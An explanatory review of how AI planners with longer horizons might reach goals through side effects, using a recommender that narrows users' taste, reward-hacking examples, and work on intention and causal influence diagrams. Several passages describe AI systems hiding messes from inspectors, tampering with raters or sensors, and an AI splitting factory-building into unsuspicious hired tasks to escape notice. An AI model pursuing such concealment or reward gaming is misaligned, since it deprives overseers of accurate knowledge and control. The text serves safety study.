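# Long-horizon consequence prediction by AI and goals reached through unnoticed side effects

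## Background on planning, prediction and side effects

An AI system that can predict further ahead has more ways to reach a goal. Some of those ways may depend on changes in the world that nobody asked for and that the system's supervisors do not notice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about a training method, warns that a system that learns from reward could learn multi-step plans that score well even though its supervisors cannot tell that the plans are bad.

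### Choosing actions by their results

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for tasks in which a system makes a series of decisions and receives scores along the way. For example, a video service might pick one film for a subscriber every evening. The program that picks the film is the *agent*, and the subscriber, the catalogue and the rest of the world make up its *environment*. The *state* is the situation when the agent chooses, including the subscriber's viewing history and current taste. The *action* is the film it picks. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after the action, here the minutes the subscriber watches. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts it to collect more reward.

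In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) distinguishes several ways to formalize such a task, and the choice matters for the film service. In a *contextual bandit*, the next state does not depend on the agent's action. Murphy's example is online advertising, where the page sets the state, the agent picks an ad, the reader clicks or does not, and the ad has no effect on the next page. A film service that assumes this cannot represent the possibility that tonight's film changes what the subscriber will like next month, although it may. In a *Markov decision process*, the next state depends on the current state and the action, so a policy can earn reward by changing the subscriber's taste. In practice, the service also sees only part of the state, because it has to estimate the subscriber's taste from clicks and viewing times.

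Rewards arrive evening after evening, and the agent needs a single quantity to maximise. That quantity is the *return*, a weighted sum of the rewards:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, with T terms in all

Here r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If the subscriber watches for 60 minutes on each of three evenings and γ is 0.9, the return is 60 + 54 + 48.6 = 162.6. If γ is 0, only tonight's reward counts and the return is 60. Murphy calls such an agent myopic. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so with a γ of 0.95 it lasts about twenty steps on average. Twenty steps take two seconds at ten steps a second, as in Murphy's illustration, but nearly three weeks at one film an evening.

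The number of terms, T, is the *horizon*, or how many steps of results count when choosing or training an action. With T = 1 the agent is again myopic. A horizon excludes all results after a fixed step, whereas a discount factor gives later results progressively less weight, and the same task can have both.

### Search and habit

In explicit look-ahead, a program starts from the present state, lists the available actions, predicts the state each would lead to, and repeats the process from each predicted state to a fixed depth. It adds up the predicted reward along each path, takes the first step of the best one, observes what happened and plans again. The number of paths grows quickly with depth. Choosing one of ten films on each of three evenings gives a thousand possible sequences, even before the program considers how the subscriber might react. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go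 and shogi, keeps its search manageable with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates the outcome of positions there is no time to play out.

Training can also make a policy favor actions that lead to later reward, so that it doesn't need to predict their consequences when it acts. Over many trial runs, the training procedure credits early actions with the reward that came later and makes those actions more likely. The finished policy then chooses an action directly from the current state. Suppose the service has learned to show the first episode of a long series on Sundays because, in training, that choice led to a week of heavy viewing. On Sunday, the program makes that choice without predicting the week's viewing. Murphy also describes mixed methods, in which a program generates imaginary sequences of events and trains the policy on them. These methods use predictions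 during training, but the finished policy can act without them.

Here, *planner* means a system that chooses actions by their expected results, whether through explicit search or through habits that training has selected. Training a planner on a short horizon does not guarantee that it will behave short-sightedly. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) but still produce coherent paragraphs.

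### World models and higher-order effects

A *world model* is whatever a system uses to make the predictions that look-ahead requires. In this broad sense, a language model's world model includes its knowledge of how people tend to answer a rude email. Murphy uses the term more narrowly for a function, usually learned from data, that takes a state and an action and gives the probable next state. AlphaZero did not need to learn such a function because it was given the rules of its games. Its successor, MuZero, did learn one, and its designers trained it to predict immediate rewards, future rewards and good moves because planning requires these predictions. A world model can therefore be good at predicting the score but unable to predict much else.

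The *first-order effect* of showing a subscriber a crime series is that they watch it. A *higher-order effect* is an effect of an action's effects. For example, the subscriber might then look for more crime series, or talk about this one at work, leading a colleague to sign up. Many higher-order effects are things other people do in response.

Two actions can have nearly the same immediate effects but very different later ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests agents on this in a grid game based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. In some levels, the agent's only task is to reach the exit, and it encounters two kinds of pattern on the way. Random patterns grow back after being disturbed, but patterns that oscillate in a regular cycle do not. The damage looks much the same at first, so the agent has to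 predict the later effects if it is to spare the fragile patterns.

Chains of higher-order effects have no natural end. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of research on AI systems that change little in the world, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a chain that starts with lifting a finger. This changes the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a different child is born and history takes a different course. Hardly anyone would call that child a side effect of lifting the finger. Naiff and Goel observe that when people speak informally of side effects, they usually mean effects that someone could predict to some degree.

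### Side effects

A *side effect* is a change in the world that the task description neither asks for nor mentions. Whether a change counts as a side effect therefore depends on how the task is worded. For example, a shift in subscribers' taste is a side effect if the instruction is to keep them watching, but it is the task itself if the instruction is to interest them in documentaries. Side effects can be harmless. Naiff and Goel borrow an extreme task from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else". Research on side effects concerns the last requirement.

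Side effects became part of the AI safety research agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which listed them among five practical problems and credited an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents". In its main example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or damage walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

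Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective about one aspect of the environment may leave an agent indifferent to all the others, so the agent might cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of the environment may already reflect what people prefer. Among their proposals was a general penalty on changing the environment, the idea behind what researchers now call impact measures. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later illustrated the difficulty with a factory, where it may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget but is hard to penalise the many things that could go wrong around it.

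Side effects are hard to define exactly. Wainwright and Eckersley remark that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, and they settle for a measure that makes sense in their game. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines side effects in terms of the agent's ability to perform tasks it might have later. The definition based on the task description is cruder, because it counts every change the description doesn't mention, even the air that the robot displaces, without specifying which changes matter.

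### Accident, means and concealment

An *accidental side effect* plays no part in why the planner chose the action or why training reinforced it, though the planner may have fully foreseen it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob knows the car will burn, but its loss is accidental in this sense because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn for some other reason.

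A *side effect used as a means* raises the score, and without that contribution the planner would not have chosen the action, or training would not have reinforced it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a recommender that manipulates users into having more predictable preferences, although its designers meant it to cater to users' existing tastes. This can happen even if the program represents nothing about taste. If films that narrow a subscriber's taste lead to more viewing later, training with a long enough horizon can make the program more likely to show them. A side effect used as a means may also do more damage than an incidental one. The same paper compares some parts of the world to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. A person's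 political beliefs may be similar, fairly robust to stray influence but vulnerable to purposeful influence.

A *concealed side effect* is a side effect that the planner uses as a means and chose partly because its overseers will not notice it. An *overseer* is the person or system that approves, rewards or corrects the planner. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and might cover the messes with something opaque. Suppose that an inspector sets the reward after looking round the room. Putting a rug over a coffee stain then raises the score because the inspector does not look under it. An effect is not concealed merely because nobody notices it. The narrowing of a subscriber's taste may escape attention for years, but it counts as concealed only if it raised the planner's reward partly because it went unnoticed, for instance because the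 engineers would have penalised it had they seen it.

Amodei and colleagues classed the covered mess as *reward hacking*, their term for a clever solution that satisfies the written objective but perverts its intent. They reserved "side effects" for cases like the vase. A side effect used as a means can fall under both headings, because the task description doesn't mention the change but the score depends on it.

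### What would count as evidence

One can find an accidental side effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley do this by running a copy of each SafeLife level in which the agent never acts and measuring how much the patterns in the two versions differ. Because some levels contain random elements, the researchers sample a thousand later states from each version and compare the averages. This comparison can show that the agent changed something, but not why. A broken vase looks the same in the comparison whether it stood on the robot's shortest path or the crash brought someone to open a door that the robot could not open.

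Showing that an effect was a means requires evidence of what the agent would do in altered circumstances. Ward and colleagues ask whether a different action would have been just as good if it had also been guaranteed to produce the effect. If the insurance money were guaranteed, Bob would have no need to light the fire, so the money was his reason. He would still light it if the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed, so destroying the car was not his reason. In the case of the film service, if the subscriber's taste were going to narrow whatever the service showed, and a more varied selection would then produce as much viewing time, the narrowing was the means. One of the test's formal versions relies on behaviour alone, without assuming anything about what a program believes. However, a policy that works by habit may keep doing what it has learned, so an experimenter might have to train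 it again under the altered conditions before its choices could show whether the effect was a means.

Testing for concealment requires varying what the overseer can see while leaving the robot able to produce the same effect. The test is whether the robot still pulls rugs over stains once the inspector has started lifting rugs. Ordinary records are a poor guide because they contain only what the overseer noticed. A year without complaints could mean that the office is clean or that rugs are hiding the stains. An investigator would first need an inspection that the overseer does not normally make, simply to find the stain. The investigator could then compare the robot's behaviour when watched and unwatched, and only that comparison bears on whether the robot used the rug partly to escape notice.

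## The argument that a better planner could reach goals indirectly

The case for expecting advanced AI to use side effects as means combines claims that several writers have defended separately. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

1. A more capable planner has a more accurate world model, and that model reaches further ahead.
2. Such a model contains more routes to any given end, including some through side effects.
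3. Training or search selects for something other than what the system's users want.
4. Selection takes the best-scoring route, so penalising the direct routes to an unwanted end leaves the indirect ones.
5. Overseers judge a plan by the effects they foresee or observe.

If all of this is true, a planner could take a series of steps that each pass inspection but together lead to an end its users do not want. The planner would not need to be malicious.

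### A recommender that narrows taste

A hypothetical recommender shows a user one item per round. An ordinary item gets 0.5 clicks on average and a sensational item gets 0.4. Three sensational items in a row permanently narrow the user's taste, and from then on sensational items get 0.8. The engineers monitor a dashboard that records clicks but not taste.

Over T rounds, showing only ordinary items earns 0.5T clicks. Showing only sensational items earns 0.4 in each of the first three rounds and 0.8 in each of the remaining T − 3, which comes to 0.8T − 1.2.

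| Horizon T | Ordinary items only | Sensational items only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The sensational plan gets 0.1 fewer clicks per round than the ordinary plan in the first three rounds and 0.3 more in each later round. The plans therefore tie at a horizon of four rounds, and the sensational one wins at five, although the user, the items and the reward are the same in both cases. A recommender with an unlimited horizon and a discount factor γ also chooses the sensational plan when γ³ exceeds 0.25, that is, when γ is above about 0.63.

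Without the narrowing, the sensational plan would yield 0.4T and lose at every horizon, so the planner is using the narrowing, a side effect, as a means. The engineers would see three slightly poor rounds and then a jump to 0.8. Judging only by clicks, they would probably count the change as an improvement.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar case, in which a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. At any horizon longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy is to expose him every time. Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning gives real recommenders the same kind of incentive, because each click reflects the user's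 taste at that moment, including any taste the recommender has produced. In both examples, the incentive follows from the assumption that the system can change the user. Neither measures how easily real tastes shift.

### How more foresight opens more routes

A theorem supports the link between capability and prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals made of up to n sub-goals, to complete in order. Its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Suppose someone gives it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. The way it chooses is evidence of which one is more likely to succeed. By posing many such choices, an outsider can estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

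√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at n = 11 and about 0.07 at n = 101. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. An agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract one from its choices.

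They also tried the method on agents that failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's conditions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the extracted model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The original proof covers only environments that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and requires competence at a smaller set of goals.

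The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The guarantee is also weak for rare events, because the error in an estimated probability can be many times larger than the probability itself. An unusual route to a goal through a side effect may depend on such an event. The theorem also does not cover a recommender with a single goal, which could still learn by trial and error that narrowing is useful.

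A longer horizon also gives the recommender more ways to profit from the side effect. Of the 32 possible sequences of five items, only the all-sensational one (3%) earns more than five ordinary items would. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten items, 312 (30%) earn more than ten ordinary items would, all by narrowing the user's taste first. Both counts assume that ordinary items still earn 0.5 after the narrowing.

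Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a broader version of this claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a post listing reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argues that a more intelligent system has options that a less intelligent one lacks, so some problems may never show up in tests of weaker systems.

Alignment researchers call one way this can go wrong an *unforeseen maximum*. A designer chooses a scoring rule because the highest-scoring option they have thought of is good, but the system considers more options, including one that scores even higher and that the designer would have rejected. At the Singularity Summit in 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for improving its compression of its sensory data, which he expected to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied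 in the question session that the system could earn more reward by building devices that encrypt very regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the keys. The data would look random until a key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing. The engineers in the recommender example make the same mistake if they compare single rounds, see 0.5 against 0.4, and expect ordinary items.

Adding options can never lower the best available score, but it may not raise it either. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists gaps in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. One is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat the best human players at tic-tac-toe, and most of a fork's value comes from having prongs on a handle. In such tasks, a planner with more foresight would find few better routes to its goal. Keeping a user's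 attention may leave more room for improvement, because the user can change.

### Selecting for a score

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that for the most valuable tasks, people have no alternative to specifying an outcome, even if a planner could reach it in bad ways. One can tell a cook exactly how to bake a cake, or ask for a cake and leave the steps to the cook. Nobody can write out the steps for curing cancer, so anyone who gives an AI that task has to describe success instead. Barnett and Gillen suggest a treatment that removes all of a patient's cancer cells, leaves the other cells intact and does the patient no other harm.

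That description covers only the patient. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials on all of them. The treatment it found might fully meet Barnett and Gillen's criterion. They would class the trials as a predictable danger of outcome-based tasks, because the description of success does not restrict the method.

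In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that when a system is trained on human approval, its reward is an unreliable measure of whether an action was good, because the system can also get the reward by deceiving or replacing the rater. He adds that raters make systematic errors. A system that learns to predict their ratings well will learn these errors too, and the highest-rated actions may be ones that exploit them.

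In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that rewards go wrong but doubts that this shows much about advanced systems. His examples include an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and put a bucket over its head. He argues that such cases involve simple systems with crude, hand-written goals, whereas language models have absorbed a good deal of moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

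An answer to a question about an outrageous plan is weak evidence about what a system would do after long training for a score. It is even weaker evidence about subtle plans, such as showing people permitted items. Thorstad also argues mainly against a stronger conclusion than the one at issue here. He accepts that some flawed rewards may go unnoticed, but asks for further argument that the resulting misalignment would be severe enough for AI systems to disempower humanity permanently. The recommender case requires only a mismatch between clicks and what users would want for themselves.

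Grace also suggests that an AI whose goals are slightly off might be no worse than a person with slightly different values, since people differ in their values without catastrophe. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that this depends on what kind of error is small. If two scoring rules differ by at most ε in every possible state, the best plan under one rule scores within 2ε of the best possible under the other. But a rule can be almost perfect in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few. Their example is a system that tampers with all the sensors so that people believe things are fine. Clicks are a score of this second kind, since they may track satisfaction well while the user's taste stays the same, but badly once the recommender has changed it.

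### Blocking one route at a time

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, uses a story to show why noticing and penalising an unwanted plan may not be enough. An AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official list, it looks for a new one. They then exclude any case of an AI forcing drugs on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to give the heroin. When they penalise the machine, it plans to pay people to give it, and after that to run an advertising campaign so that people take the drug voluntarily.

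The later plans are more indirect than the earlier ones. Each penalty covers the methods the programmers had in mind, and the remaining plans put more machines, people and decisions between the AI and the drug. Arbital's entry compares this with companies that respond to a new law by finding the nearest practice that still obeys its wording.

The entry also gives conditions for the pattern. The system must search for whatever serves its goal, the domain must be too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbouring strategies, and the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that one could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square would serve the same purpose.

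The recommender example is closer to tic-tac-toe, because there are only two kinds of item and everyone knows what each one does. A rule against three sensational items in a row would therefore prevent the narrowing, and ordinary items would earn the most at every horizon. A real catalogue might contain thousands of items that narrow taste in similar ways, and the engineers might have labelled many of them ordinary. The claim that indirect routes survive a penalty therefore applies to large, poorly understood sets of options, and it can fail where the set is small.

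Barnett and Gillen explain why it may be hard to write better penalties. A system can easily get round a ban on false statements by telling the truth selectively. A ban on manipulating someone would be harder to evade, but applying it requires judging whether the conversation made the person's beliefs less accurate. That is an outcome, so enforcing the ban requires the kind of prediction that the engineers lacked in the first place. Barnett and Gillen do not think such rules are impossible, but they think the rules have to withstand a system that is creatively searching for loopholes.

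In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader named Paul doubts that anyone would build such a system. It seems hopeless to him to design a system that maximises one quantity and forbids a list of bad solutions, and he expects sensible developers to work on other designs. His prediction is about what developers will do, not about what would happen if they built such a system.

### Whether systems will search for strange routes

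Grace mainly questions how goal-directed AI systems will be. A perfect maximiser takes any opportunity that raises its score. Real systems may only tend to bring about a result in familiar circumstances, and she calls the weaker kinds "weak pseudo-agents". She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north when in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but she would not expect it to find "new and strange routes" to a tidy house, because its behaviour does not come from searching for ways to tidy it.

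Grace also thinks the market may favour such systems. If strong maximisers cause expensive surprises, customers will prefer something that meets most of their needs without those surprises, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that customers would still buy more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some side effects fall on other people. In the recommender example, the company would get the extra clicks and the user would end up with narrower taste.

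Jenner and Treutlein reply that the difficulty of the task matters. An AI can drive a car by familiar methods, but a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity has so far failed to do must, almost by definition, find a new method. They add that most new methods include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They support this claim with the unintended side effects of existing systems, so it is a generalisation from experience and does not rule out harmless new methods.

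Barnett and Gillen reach a similar conclusion by considering the obstacles that arise in hard tasks. Nobody can prepare a response to every obstacle in a research project lasting years, so a successful system must work out responses as it goes, checking which ones still lead to the result. They accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that such a system can also follow constraints. But they claim that any system able to do this kind of science must be goal-directed enough to get around obstacles, which may include badly written constraints.

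Neither reply covers the recommender, whose task is easy, but the recommender poses a different problem for Grace's argument. A program that follows one fixed rule, such as showing sensational items, would look like one of her weak pseudo-agents. Yet training on rewards over five or more rounds could have selected that rule because it narrows users' tastes. Grace's argument therefore offers some reassurance about strange routes that a system would have to invent after training, but not about those that training has already found.

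Thorstad objects that agents do not always use a means that would help them reach their goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, a planner might not produce a side effect that would raise its score, because it might have learned other goals or constraints that outweigh the gain. The objection is strongest against predictions about systems such as language models, which learn from a great deal of human writing. It is weak against predictions about a recommender trained on clicks alone, which has no other goals or constraints to weigh against the score.

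### Inspecting a plan before it runs

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that overseers who judge plans without regard to the planner's reasons for proposing them will fail to reject bad ones when the planner is more capable than they are. A plan's effects depend on a world that people understand incompletely, so they "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". A plan that people could not have made themselves works because of something they did not know, such as what a certain series of actions would do. The same ignorance prevents them from working out the plan's other results. He compares the overseers to someone in the thirteenth century who studies an accurate design for an air conditioner and still cannot tell that cold air will come out.

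Yudkowsky argues that if overseers could foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, the AI would be much weaker than people in that domain. This seems too strong as a general rule. Mathematicians can check a proof that they could not have found, and a planner might be able to explain the fact its overseers are missing. But a plan is harder to check than a proof, because it acts on the world and may have effects that nobody thought to ask about.

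The recommender requires much less than this. Its engineers could understand every item and correctly predict the next round's clicks, yet still approve three sensational items one at a time. Their mistake would be judging each item separately when the effect depends on the sequence.

### Long plans have more ways to fail

Some people who expect the worst of AI doubt that it would use elaborate schemes. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would favour fast plans over slow ones, other things being equal, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century. They also expect it to favour direct control, because a plan is less reliable when it depends on other people's decisions. In a footnote, they mention people who fear that an AI will slowly persuade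 humanity to stop having children. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why an AI would choose such a slow method if a faster one were available.

The argument is weaker for longer plans, because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, a three-step plan succeeds 73% of the time and a ten-step plan only 35%. Grace describes a possible future in which schemes can get only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty makes them unworkable. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that chaotic systems may set a firmer limit.

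Oversight can remove the advantage of a direct plan. If overseers stop a direct plan four times out of five, a ten-step plan with a 35% chance of success is more likely to work. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, in which an AI that needs its own factories begins by hiring people for small, separate tasks. The tasks don't look suspicious, and the people don't know about each other. The plan is less reliable because it depends on human decisions, but it attracts less attention than an open attempt would.

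A long horizon can also make an unreliable route worthwhile. Suppose that three sensational items narrow the user's taste only with probability s, and that the recommender returns to ordinary items if they don't. Trying gives up 0.3 clicks for an expected gain of 0.3 × s × (T − 3), so it is worthwhile whenever s is greater than 1/(T − 3). The attempt has to work more than half the time if there are five rounds, but only more than a tenth of the time if there are thirteen. The calculation would change if a failure led the engineers to shut the recommender down, rather than losing only a fraction of a click.

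### Which premises are empirical

Some of the argument follows from logic. Giving a planner more options cannot lower its best possible score, and a perfect maximiser with one option blocked takes the best of the rest. The theorem about world models is also proved, for agents and environments that meet its conditions. How far ahead existing systems can predict, and whether they use those predictions, has to be measured.

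The other premises depend on the system and domain. Only investigation can show how many of the routes that a better model opens run through side effects, and the answer may differ between tic-tac-toe and a video service. For each system, developers have to find out where the score departs from what users want, and whether training has produced something that looks for a way around a penalty or something that just stops. It is almost self-evident that overseers judge by what they foresee or observe, but how much harm they miss is a factual question.

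The recommender's engineers could test the crucial assumption directly by showing some users three sensational items in a row and others a mixture, then asking both groups what they would like to see. They cannot learn this from the dashboard, because a satisfied user and a user whose taste has narrowed may click equally often.

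## When a side effect is the means to a goal

If the engineers run that experiment and find that three sensational items in a row do narrow people's taste, they will know that the recommender has this effect, but not whether it shows the items because of the effect. Philosophers have long argued about the same distinction in human action.

### The doctrine of double effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need.

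The standard example compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. According to the doctrine of double effect, terror bombing is wrong but tactical bombing may be permissible. Even though the tactical bomber doesn't intend the deaths, the target must be important enough to justify them, and Michael Walzer argues that the attackers must also accept extra risk to reduce the harm. Similarly, a doctor can't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the death was only a side effect.

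With AI planners, the distinction between means and side effects is useful mainly because it helps predict behaviour. If the civilians leave before the raid, the tactical bomber's plan still works, but the terror bomber has to follow them or choose another town. If a recommender gets more reward by narrowing users' tastes, preventing this will reduce its reward, and more training may lead it to find another way to narrow them. A recommender that narrows tastes only as a side effect has no such tendency.

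The distinction is hard to apply when the harm is very close to the means, which is known as the *problem of closeness*. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber strictly needs only for the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that the civilians are dead. One could therefore describe their actual deaths as a side effect, which seems absurd. Philosophers have proposed various ways to rule out such descriptions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution.

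The same problem would arise with a real recommender. A person whose taste narrows may want sensational items more and also lose interest in everything else. If only the stronger appetite produces extra clicks, someone could call the lost interests an accident. The numerical example avoids this problem because it has a single variable for taste, either narrowed or not, but engineers studying real users would have to decide which changes to count as one effect.

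Experiments by Joshua Knobe showed that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. If the bystander did it to save five people, many would call the death a side effect. If the bystander did it to save a rare wildflower, they may say the bystander intended the death, although the death contributes nothing to the goal in either case. Engineers who dislike what a recommender does to its users could make the same mistake, so they need a test that does not depend on their approval.

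### Holding the effect fixed

One way to test whether a side effect is the means to a goal is to hold the effect fixed and check whether the planner would still choose the same plan. If taste could not narrow, the recommender would not choose the sensational plan, because that plan would do worse at every horizon, so the narrowing is the means.

Ward and colleagues, who gave the example of Bob's garage fire, instead guarantee the effect to hold it fixed. The table shows expected clicks over ten rounds under both kinds of test.

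| Condition | Ten ordinary items | Ten sensational items | Three ordinary, then seven sensational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rules | 5.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Taste never narrows | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Taste narrows after round three, whatever the user sees | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Taste is narrow from the start | 5.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 |

Under the normal rules, showing ten sensational items earns the most. If taste will narrow after the third round anyway, the recommender no longer has to give anything up to cause the narrowing, so it earns more by showing ordinary items for three rounds and then switching to sensational ones. This change in the best plan again shows that the narrowing is the means.

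In the last row, the user's taste is narrow from the start, and ten sensational items are still the best choice. The recommender's behaviour would not change, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the narrowing was an accident. Ward and colleagues' formal definition avoids this mistake by fixing the effect as it would have occurred under the original plan, which here means that the user's taste narrows after three rounds.

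An agent may also have several reasons for an action, none of which is sufficient alone. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth £20 to her and the donation costs £30, so giving leaves her £30 better off. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, keeping her money would leave her only £20 better off, so she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping her money would leave her £40 better off, so she would not give. The definition therefore uses the smallest sets of effects that would change her decision if they were guaranteed. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, but the mailing list does not.

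Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In a case that Ward and colleagues borrow, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not run him over in order to kill him.

Applying the definition directly requires knowing the planner's world model and its scoring rule, both of which are hard to read from a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that requires neither. An investigator fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the policy changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that responds optimally whenever an outcome is fixed in this way and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet this condition at best approximately.

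Researchers have applied the behavioural test to agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In one version of the training, the coin was always at the far right. When it was later put directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not its reason for running. But training had reinforced running to the right because it led to the coin. A test on a finished policy can therefore miss an effect that explains how the policy arose.

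Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", so it treated "monkey" as a means. The result was harder to interpret in another trial, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user. More plausibly, it refused because the added sentence drew attention to the explosive. The researchers had meant that sentence to fix one outcome, but it also gave the model new information.

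### Causal influence diagrams

A behavioural test requires a working system. Designers can look for the same problem earlier by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. For the recommender, they would proceed as follows:

1. Draw a square for the decision, which is the series of items to show.
2. Draw a diamond for the score, which is the number of clicks.
3. Draw a circle for every other relevant variable, including the user's original taste and their later taste.
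4. Draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The items affect both clicks and later taste, and later taste affects clicks.
5. Draw an arrow into the decision from everything the recommender can observe when it chooses, such as an estimate of the user's original taste.

The finished diagram has two routes from the decision to the score:

items → clicks

items → later taste → clicks

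Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, or control incentive for short. Roughly, an agent has one over a variable if it can affect its score by influencing that variable. To check this, take the best available decision and work out its expected score. Then suppose that the variable, and nothing else, behaves as it would have under some different decision d. There is a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, some d makes

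E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total score, X is the variable and E is the expected value. Over ten rounds, the sensational plan gets 6.8 clicks. It would get only 4.0 if the user saw the same items but kept the taste of someone who had seen only ordinary ones. The recommender therefore has a control incentive over the user's later taste.

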